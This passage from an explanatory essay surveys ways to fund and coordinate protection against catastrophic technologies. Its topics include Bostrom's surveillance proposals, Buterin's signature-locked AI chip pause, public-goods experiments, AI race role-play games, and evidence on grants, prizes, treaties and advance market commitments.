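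Lack of foresight is as much a problem for bans as for steering. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies and how they lead to one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. He thinks controlling invention at its source makes more sense than policing its results, and compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car. But mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars, and nobody has yet seen a technology destroy civilisation. A published map of the most dangerous discoveries would also be very useful to anyone looking for one. Bostrom warns that even risk assessment can increase risk in this way.

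### World government and mass surveillance

Bostrom sees only two general ways out of the semi-anarchic condition. One is policing within states that is good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and the other is a global body able to enforce agreements between states. Some vulnerabilities would need both. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) with cameras and microphones. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can send police or drones.

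Bostrom offers no overall judgement on whether the benefits of this outweigh the drawbacks, so Cremer and Kemp are unfair to call it his preferred solution. He warns that surveillance could help despots survive, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he argues that the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that it might be too late to build them once a danger becomes visible.

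Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveillance would work. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This counts against modest expansions of existing programmes, but less against a system that watches everyone all the time.

Their stronger objection is that the powerful states, arms industries and giant technology companies that create most of the dangerous technologies would also control the cameras. Buterin similarly expects AI safety laws to exempt the military by default, even though he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Bostrom himself accepts that better control within states could make wars between them worse. The bloodiest wars in history depended on modern states that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations efficiently.

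Governments may also use the fear of catastrophe to take powers they keep afterwards. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for how severe the disaster was. That is only a correlation, and countries with such powers may differ in other ways that affect the death toll.

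Surveillance could even create more people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut Type 1 risk by only about 5 to 10%, because one of them would be enough if a technology were sufficiently easy and destructive. By the same logic, doubling their number might not raise the risk very much.

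World government has a more basic weakness as an answer to the circularity objection, because countries that cannot agree to slow one line of research are unlikely to agree to obey a common authority on matters of life and death. Bostrom notes that a superpower could impose order without agreement if it became dominant enough. But rivals would have strong reasons to resist, and the struggle for dominance could cause the war or reckless technology race that world government was meant to prevent.

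More limited measures avoid some of these dangers. Bostrom suggests background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies so that not everyone can own a machine. He also describes surveillance systems that would work only with the permission of several independent parties and reveal only the information an official legitimately needs. Like protective technology, such measures would cover only some threats.

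### Buterin's pause button

Buterin distrusts restraint, but he would support temporarily cutting the world's computing power by at least 90% if liability failed to make AI safe. He thinks one year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

In the most advanced version of the idea, manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Each set of signatures would apply to all such hardware worldwide, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army. Random inspections would check that the chips were in place.

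The design greatly reduces the agreement needed in an emergency, because the hardware needs all three signatures and any one body can stop it by refusing to sign. If each body has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency in time, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 99%. But the design also makes false alarms more likely. If each body has a 5% chance of refusing by mistake in a given year, the chance of an unnecessary pause that year is 14%. A government that gained influence over one of the bodies could also threaten to shut down everyone's AI.

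Buterin calls the pause a temporary stopgap, because he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. People would have to use the time to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

Governments would also have to agree on the scheme long before they needed it. They might be able to start with only a few companies. According to Nielsen, people in the chip industry say that competitors would find it surprisingly hard to match ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the United States has already pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Buterin, who wants limits that apply equally to everyone, worries that controls aimed at one side will encourage a race.

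Even with full agreement, older chips would keep running without signatures. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, locked chips would make up half of the total after one year and 88% after three. It would take a little more than three years for them to pass 90%, the minimum share Buterin wants to be able to switch off.

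## Experiments and surveys on paying for shared protection

A system for pausing AI, like a shared vaccine fund, would require many parties to pay in advance to avoid a disaster. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem on a small scale in experiments where groups of volunteers play with real money. The players avoid a loss if they contribute enough in total, but each would rather the others paid.

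### Raising a fixed sum or losing everything

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard game in 2008, with students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, players kept their remaining money, and if it fell short, they risked losing all of that money. Ten groups played at each of three risk levels. Five groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one when it was 50% and none when it was 10%.

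The failures at a 10% risk of loss made financial sense. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, while one who paid nothing would keep €36 on average even if the group failed. At 50%, the two choices were worth the same. At 90%, a player who paid nothing would keep only €4 on average if the group failed, but half the groups still didn't raise the money.

Those players couldn't talk to one another, but in a similar Australian game, players could announce targets and pledges. They were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if their group failed to raise the required sum. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that nine of ten groups succeeded. The two games differ in other ways, so communication may not explain the whole improvement.

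### When nobody knows how much is enough

Nobody knows how much protective research would prevent an engineered pandemic, whereas Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge, then decided once how many chips to buy.

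When players knew both the target and the damage, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than promised. When the damage could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. But when the target could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups did. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

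Uncertainty about the damage hardly matters because a player should pay whether the damage is at the low or high end of the range. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, a player who buys none saves €6, but loses €0.75 in earnings from the chips they didn't buy and at least €10 in damage.

Uncertainty about the target weakens each player's reason to pay, turning an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma even though the danger is no smaller. Once the group has more than 100 chips, each extra one raises its chance of safety by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the chip's own €0.05, far less than the €1 it costs. It is worth €2 to all ten players together. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the expensive ones to others.

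Barrett and Dannenberg calculated in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) that cooperation should fail once the range of possible targets is wider than about 16 chips, and they tested this with narrower ranges. The second column of the table assumes that the rest of the group buys enough for the chip to make a difference.

| Possible targets | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
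|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The remaining six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30% chance of safety, so behaviour changed sharply between that game and the next. (The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups.)

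Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 made players more honest, but no group avoided the loss. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better forecasts will rally funders.

Better information may also arrive late. Hurlstone and colleagues put 240 people in groups of six and gave them the same starting sum and choices as in Milinski's experiment, but in dollars. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth of ten rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range. Of the groups that knew the target, 90% raised at least $120. Among the uncertain groups, 30% did so without a new range, 40% when the new range was $84 to $156, and 70% when it was $108 to $132.

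With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. But the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, so a joint effort can recover from a poor start. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups raised the $132, or $22 per player, needed to be completely safe.

Funders cannot estimate the threshold for disaster from a pandemic or superintelligent AI to within 10%, but they can choose joint projects with known costs. If a vaccine trial needs $200 million, each funder can see whether its share will complete the budget. Knowing the cost makes funders more likely to complete any one project, but it doesn't tell them how many to pay for, because they don't know whether one vaccine will be enough to stop a pandemic.

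Unequal wealth can also make cooperation harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which software made three of six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. This left the second group richer, but they continued to give much less. Groups succeeded far more often when players could announce pledges, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. A large foundation may need to say early and publicly that it will pay more than an equal share.

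### Pledges that count only if enough people make them

An assurance contract helps funders who are waiting for others to commit, though not those who intend to free-ride. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates it with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. The mayor signs people up and work begins only if enough of them join, so nobody wastes effort on a dike that is too low. Similarly, many crowdfunding campaigns collect pledges only if the total reaches the target.

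Such a contract can still fail because everyone expects it to. If signing up takes even a little trouble, people who expect the campaign to miss its target won't bother. Tabarrok's solution was to pay those who signed if the target is missed.

If a project costs €300 million and is worth €60 million to each of ten foundations, the organiser could ask each for €30 million and promise a €6 million bonus to every foundation that signs if the campaign fails. If all ten must sign for the project to go ahead, a foundation that signs gets either the project, for a net gain of €30 million, or the bonus, while one that refuses gets nothing. Each foundation should therefore sign whatever it expects the others to do, and if all ten see this, the organiser never pays a bonus.

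The contract is weaker if nine signatures are enough, because a foundation that expects the other nine to sign gains €60 million by staying out. The organiser must also know roughly what the project is worth to each foundation. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people value a project very differently and the organiser does not know how much each person values it. An organiser seeking the highest profit from a large group would then choose terms under which the campaign fails half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, an online post, argues that these contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who all value something above a known minimum. This may be less of a problem for ten foundations that know one another than for a public appeal.

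Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) later tested the idea in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. They put American undergraduates in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars. Each player privately knew what the project was worth to them, from 20 to 100. All the projects were worth funding, and everyone could see the total as it rose.

| Terms if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
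|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on pledges from the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but the early bonus was cheaper. Average pledges in failed campaigns imply that the ordinary bonus cost about 21 experimental dollars per campaign and the early one about 13, including successful campaigns, which cost nothing. When the bonus was available throughout, players often waited until the last few seconds and then misjudged what the others would do. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered.

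Bonuses also help when people gain by holding out. In an experiment by the same three economists, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a sale went ahead only if enough owners agreed to sell, and owners who refused could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the required number nearly twice as often as groups without one. In *Signaling Quality* (2025), the three argue that a bonus can indicate that a project is good, because an organiser who expects a weak project to get little support has a reason not to promise money if it fails.

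Tabarrok presents these results in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) as a challenge to Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised system of prices could supply the right amount of a public good, because people gain by understating what it is worth to them. The experiments support the narrower claim that a bonus gets more worthwhile projects funded. Even under the best scheme, a third of these projects still failed, and someone had to put up the bonus money. A foundation could put up the bonus for other funders' joint projects, and would pay it only when a project failed to get funded.

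### Playing at AI races

Protective projects also depend on developers holding back, which far fewer experiments have studied. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which had 338 online participants, falling behind was associated with unsafe choices. Participants played for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points. Since unsafe development earned at most 2.4 points a round, the prize was worth far more than everything else a player could earn in a typical game.

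Unsafe choices could make the winner lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor a participant's general caution had a clear effect, although the experimenters had predicted that both would. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was what the opponent had just done. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

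This is consistent with models in which developers match their rivals, and suggests that caution, like recklessness, might spread when others can see it. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating it as causal.

Role-play exercises allow far more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams, which represent two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions of any sort, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, which it may keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reflects on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

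Companies usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players stole AI models and research secrets in almost every game. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, by nationalising a company or partnering with it. Players often cheated on agreements to slow down. When one bloc was about to win, the other sometimes attacked to stop it. American elections disrupted long-term plans. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

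These findings are the impressions of three facilitators who had also designed the game, compared notes between sessions and wrote the paper. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave each team its own victory conditions, so some racing was to be expected. Facilitators used their own judgement to decide whether a treaty held or an AI was safe. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This made the players' moves better informed, but it also meant that many of them arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go.

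Role-play can therefore reveal moves and problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a losing side's temptation to use force or the effect of an election on a treaty. An official who has played through the collapse of an agreement may also write a better one. But role-play cannot show how likely these outcomes are. If treaties failed in 30 of 43 games, that would not mean a real treaty had a 70% chance of failing, because the players do not risk losing an election, a company or a war.

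### What people say they want

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but respondents were much more divided about whether AI progress should be faster or slower. This fits the argument that people agree more easily on speeding up protection than on restraint.

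The American public is more willing to slow AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or at all. The institute could have chosen wording that favoured its cause, but Gallup also found majority support for caution.

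None of these questions asked people to give anything up themselves. A researcher can want society to do more safety research and still work on something else. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in 2024 that only about 2% of AI research was on safety. This doesn't show that the researchers were insincere, because many would need a grant or a new employer before they could switch. A voter who accepts slower AI may likewise not accept a higher tax to pay for defences against AI.

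Barrett and Dannenberg compared what players in a game proposed and pledged with what they paid. When the target could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, players proposed that their group buy 166 on average, pledged 158 between them and bought 77. When they knew the target was 150, they pledged 147 and bought 151. Players in the uncertain game later said they had used proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to pay. Public support for AI safety is more like the uncertain game, since no one has told voters how much protection is enough or what their share would cost.

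Milinski's team later found that people cooperated less when the reward for reaching a common goal was delayed by several weeks, and even less when the benefit went to future generations, as the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports. Much of the case for preventing extinction rests on the benefit to future generations, so polls may overstate what people would pay for it.

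### From students to foundations and ministries

A student who fails in one of these games loses about €15. Foundation staff and ministers have more at stake, but their personal interests may depend less on whether the disaster happens. Foundation staff spend someone else's money and may keep their jobs even if a programme turns out to have been useless. Ministers answer to voters who may resent paying more than a neighbouring country does.

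The games also leave out the disagreements that make protective technology hard to fund. The players all knew that the danger was real, how much they could lose and which purchases would prevent it. Actual funders disagree about whether AI alignment research reduces risk or increases it. The success rates in the games are therefore probably higher than actual funders would achieve. Assurance contracts would also work less well among such funders, because a funder that considers a project harmful would not want it to succeed.

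In other respects, organisations have advantages over strangers in a laboratory. They can sign contracts, check one another's spending and deal with the same partners for years. Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once and could not punish a broken promise.

The best evidence that some of this carries over comes from real donors. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) varied the fundraising letters that a university sent to 3,000 households. Telling households that the university had already raised 67% of its goal, rather than 10%, increased contributions nearly sixfold. Promising a refund if the campaign failed increased them by 20%. These were private gifts to a local project, which is very different from a ministry's budget for pandemic defence, but the donors were spending their own money and did not think they were playing a game.

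The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to large funders than its size. It is reasonable to expect a foundation to be more willing to join a project that has a fixed budget and most of the money already committed, but not to expect eight out of ten such projects to succeed. Large funders could test this on their own joint projects by offering refund bonuses for a random selection and comparing how many projects reach their targets with and without the bonuses.

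## Statistical studies of redirecting research and of funding methods

A fully funded joint project still needs scientists, and most of those who could do the work are already working on something else. Economists have used records of grants, patents and publications to estimate what it costs to redirect them, and to test whether a treaty, a war or a pandemic can shift a whole field toward a new goal.

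### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets most applicants propose their own topics. It also issues calls for research on narrow subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to interest scientists in a topic they would not have chosen. He measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier publications and checked whether the scientist applied. If scientists apply for topics far from their earlier work only when the grant is large, their applications show how much money makes up for a given change of topic.

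Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change research direction by 30%, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used a different scale and found that even a small change required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The money is research funding rather than a personal payment, so the funder also gets the research, but moving 25 scientists by 30% would take something like $100 million in grants.

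Familiarity with a topic matters much more than money. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Funders can therefore save a great deal by looking for people whose work is already close to the problem. An engineer who studies how dust moves through buildings could probably switch to airborne viruses more easily than a virologist could switch to ventilation. Where few such people exist, training students may be cheaper than persuading established professors, although Myers did not test this.

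Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Because these budget limits decided many of the awards, the comparison is good evidence that the grants caused the differences. The $4 million figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how scientists weigh money against effort.

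A single grant seems to redirect a scientist for a few years, so a funder that wants a lasting change should expect to keep paying. Myers knew of no grant meant just to let a laboratory change its focus. But Myers found that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the high switching costs.

Scientists who move to a new topic may also lose some of their influence. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals each one cited with those its author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less likely their new work was to be among the most cited in its field. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

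Researchers sometimes move because their old line of work is failing, in which case the move itself may not be what lowers their impact. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at moves prompted by outside events, such as Covid or the retraction of other people's papers that a researcher had relied on, and found that the penalty remained. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed a working-paper version, praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. It also called for more attention to the benefits of moving. Citations are a poor measure of those benefits in protective research, since a modest paper on how to make masks fit better could save many lives but attract few citations.

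### When a whole field moves

Large numbers of researchers changed topic in 2020 despite these costs. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, in *What Drives Innovation?* (2022), compared the number of clinical trials for Covid with the number expected from the size of its market. Before the pandemic, a disease with twice the market attracted about 40% more trials. Covid attracted 7 to 20 times as many trials as this pattern implies. The total number of new trials rose by 38% in 2020, with little sign of a fall in trials for other diseases. Public research institutions ran about 70% of the Covid trials, so the prospect of profit cannot explain most of the response.

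Much of this effort was badly coordinated, even though the researchers shared a goal. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration found in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in Covid drug trials were in trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Thousands of doctors wanted to help, but many ran small trials of their own instead of enrolling their patients in a big one.

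The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the use of CFCs, allows a more careful test of whether joint policy changes what people invent. Some commentators think chemical companies already had substitutes and that the treaty changed little. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 chemicals experts considered the best substitutes. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but are unrelated to the ozone layer.

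Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year, and the number was not rising. Between 1988 and 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400%. But about 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, so this method counts some inventions more than once. Dugoua also counted each patent once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record before the treaty. This gave smaller, safer estimates of the percentage increases, about 135% for patents (84 more a year) and about 180% for articles.

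Patenting climbed gradually after governments signed the treaty, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would have rushed to patent those. Pressure from consumers is also an unlikely explanation, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer appliances. Manufacturers had begun looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made its limits credible to companies.

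Dugoua took 12 of the 14 chemicals from a report of December 1988, more than a year after the treaty, so her list may favour substitutes on which research was already growing rapidly. Her estimate also includes the effects of everything that followed the signing, such as national laws and the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, so it measures a sustained international effort rather than the signing alone.

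Even so, her results suggest that restraint can speed up protective technology by creating a market for substitutes. They also help explain how a treaty can grow stronger. Economic theory predicts that countries will sign only agreements that cost them little, and the original protocol required only a 50% cut by 1998. Dugoua argues that this modest but binding limit pushed companies to make substitutes cheaper, which let governments agree to a complete ban a few years later. However, many of the new chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the industry had to look for substitutes again.

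Wartime research contracts had longer-lasting effects than the NIH's calls. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on military problems such as radar. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions it funded and found that the contracts helped create clusters of technology companies across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The clusters seem to have kept growing because inventors and companies benefited from being near one another.

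Scale may explain the difference. An NIH grant supports a laboratory that can easily return to its old topic, whereas the wartime programme gave whole regions trained staff, suppliers and customers. But the government chose contractors for their ability to help win the war, and regions with capable contractors might have grown quickly anyway. Some of the growth may also have displaced growth in other regions, in which case the country gained less than the clusters did.

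Myers's comparison of equally good proposals comes closest to an experiment, because chance helped decide who got the money. Dugoua's study and the wartime one rely on comparison groups, which show the effect of the treaty or the war only if both groups would have developed alike without it. The trial counts show how much research can shift, but they can't show which policy caused the shift, because every country had Covid.

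In all these cases, somebody had settled the goal first. The NIH chose the topics of its calls, the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol agreed which chemicals to cut, and hardly anyone doubted what wartime or Covid research was for. People who fund alignment research or brain-computer interfaces have not agreed on a goal. The studies show what money and law can achieve after such an agreement, but not whether these funders can reach one.

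### Choosing how to pay

Grants are push funding and prizes are pull funding. Suppose two firms could each spend $100 million trying to develop a vaccine. Firm A has a 50% chance of success and firm B has a 10% chance, but the funder cannot tell which is which. If it gives each firm a $100 million grant, it spends $200 million and has a 55% chance of getting at least one vaccine. If it instead offers $200 million to any firm that succeeds, only A will try. The funder then has a 50% chance of getting a vaccine, at an expected cost of $100 million.

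The prize is better value unless the funder badly needs the extra five percentage points. To attract B as well, the funder would have to offer $1 billion for each success, at an expected cost of $600 million. In a preliminary theoretical draft, *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, Sayed and Snyder (2026) find the same pattern more generally. The cheapest scheme almost always includes some pull funding, but a funder that has to choose between grants and pull funding should use grants if it needs a very high chance of success or if few firms could do the work. Both conditions are likely to hold for a vaccine against a dangerous new virus.

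Their model assumes that everyone keeps to the contract and that firms can afford to wait for a prize, but neither is guaranteed. In an American programme to develop a malaria vaccine, researchers diverted grant money and the project director later pleaded guilty to accepting kickbacks. With a prize, the programme would not have paid for work that nobody did, but it would also have shut out any honest team that could not raise money in advance.

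The US government uses more than a dozen methods of funding innovation and spends about $150 billion a year on research and development. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) propose choosing among these methods by asking whether the funder can describe the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify the people most able to find it. The table lists the methods that make the fullest use of what the funder knows.

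| Can describe the problem? | Can specify a solution? | Can identify capable teams? | Methods to consider first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | Training people and building up a field; research tax credits |
| No | – | Yes | Grants to researchers who choose their own topics; in-house research |
| Yes | No | No | A prize for the best entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | Managed research programmes; joint ventures; research contracts |
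| Yes | Yes | No | A prize for meeting a fixed target; payments for milestones; advance market commitments; subsidies for each unit sold |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contracts; grants for specific projects; loans |

Different protective technologies suit different funding methods. A government could promise to pay for a vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two major groups of coronaviruses, because a trial can show whether a product meets that standard. It cannot offer a prize for a safe AI system, because nobody knows how to specify or test for one. If the government knows which teams are capable, Clancy and colleagues would advise it to consider a managed programme in which researchers can change course as they learn. If it doesn't know, it could reward whichever team does best on some narrower test.

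A funder's promise to pay for a product can fail when the technology is too far from ready, as happened with American biofuel policy. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel, which gave ethanol producers a guaranteed market and a reason to expand. Producers of ethanol from corn had a mature process and met their targets. Producers of ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still had scientific problems that a guaranteed market could not solve, and they fell so far short that regulators repeatedly lowered the requirement.

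Milestone payments are a compromise between grants and prizes. After a contract with a single company to resupply the International Space Station fell through, NASA held an open competition and paid companies fixed sums as they reached agreed stages of development. This let newer companies such as SpaceX take part. For protective research, milestones also give politicians progress to show voters. With a pure prize, years may pass before anyone can see that the programme is working, which makes it easy to cut when budgets are tight.

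Funding several teams may be no safer than funding one. If ten teams pursue vaccines that all rely on the same mistaken idea about the immune system, all ten will fail. An open prize does nothing to prevent this, but a programme manager can insist on different approaches. Clancy and colleagues base their framework on economic theory and selected cases, and leave future work to test whether funders who follow it get better results. They also assume that the goal deserves public money.

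### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is meant to reassure vaccine makers that buyers will not force the price down after the companies have paid for the research. Donors set money aside and promise to top up the price of any vaccine that meets a published standard. In return, the companies agree to keep selling at a low price after the subsidy ends. If no vaccine qualifies, the donors pay no subsidy.

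In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first large commitment, worth $1.5 billion, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies received $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 later. With a top-up of $3.50 a dose, the fund could subsidise about 430 million doses, enough to give 143 million children three doses each. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer was not a neutral judge, because he had long promoted the idea.

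Few people doubt that the vaccines saved lives, but they disagree about how much the commitment contributed. Sayed and Snyder give it too much credit when they write that it led to the development of a pneumococcal vaccine. One had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the companies now called Pfizer and GSK were far along with improved versions before the commitment took effect. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that most of the subsidy went to these two companies for products they would have made anyway, at prices that were still too high.

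Supporters reply that the commitment's main aim for such advanced products was to get companies to build enough factories to supply poor countries. Kremer and his co-authors noted that coverage in those countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines may differ in many other ways. The Serum Institute of India's cheaper vaccine, which the World Health Organization approved in 2019, is a better candidate for an invention that the commitment encouraged, though the Gates Foundation also helped to pay for the research directly.

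The case is therefore evidence that advance commitments can get a nearly finished vaccine to more people, but much weaker evidence on whether they can produce a new one. A commitment to buy something that may take fifteen years to invent also has to stay in force through several elections. American agencies generally have to spend money within a period that Congress sets, and Clancy and colleagues note that an outside organisation may therefore have to hold the funds.

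### Paying for failed attempts

Governments and charities could also pay a company only if its drug fails. Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*, recommend this when a drug would earn a fair amount if it worked, but not quite enough to justify the risk of testing it. The payment would cover part of the trial's cost, like an insurance policy.

Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a successful drug earns $200 million. A firm with a 40% chance of success expects to lose $20 million, so it needs help. A firm with a 60% chance expects to gain $20 million and would go ahead anyway, but it has an incentive to claim that it needs help too. The table does not account for the delay before later payments arrive.

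| Offer | Expected cost if the chance of success is 40% | Expected cost if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million in advance | $20 million | $20 million |
| $50 million for success | $20 million | $30 million |
| $33.3 million for failure | $20 million | $13.3 million |

All three offers are just large enough to persuade the firm that needs help. The payment for failure wastes the least money on the firm that doesn't need help, because a strong drug rarely fails.

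Firms might fail on purpose to collect the payment. In this example, the weaker firm merely breaks even when it does its best, so it would profit from a sham trial that cost less than $33.3 million. Ridley and colleagues therefore limit the payment and use it only for drugs whose market is good enough that firms still prefer to succeed. They also advise against paying for both success and failure, because that amounts to a grant that arrives late, and companies value late money less.

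When they applied their model to real diseases, failure payments alone worked best for tuberculosis, provided that testing costs less than $1 billion. Malaria drugs have a weaker market, so the best option in the model was a reward for success of about $2 billion, with a smaller amount in advance. HIV drugs generally needed no public help with late-stage trials in the model because they already sell well. Funders now rely almost entirely on grants for all three diseases. These results are calculations from estimated costs and profits, not evidence from a funder that tried the method. Paying for failure would probably do little to encourage development of a vaccine against a virus that may never appear, because even a successful vaccine would have almost no sales.

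### Letting many small donors decide

All the methods described so far need a funder that knows what it wants. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, lets the public decide how to divide a pool of matching money. A project that receives gifts of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets a total of (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)², and the pool pays the difference between this total and the sum of the gifts.

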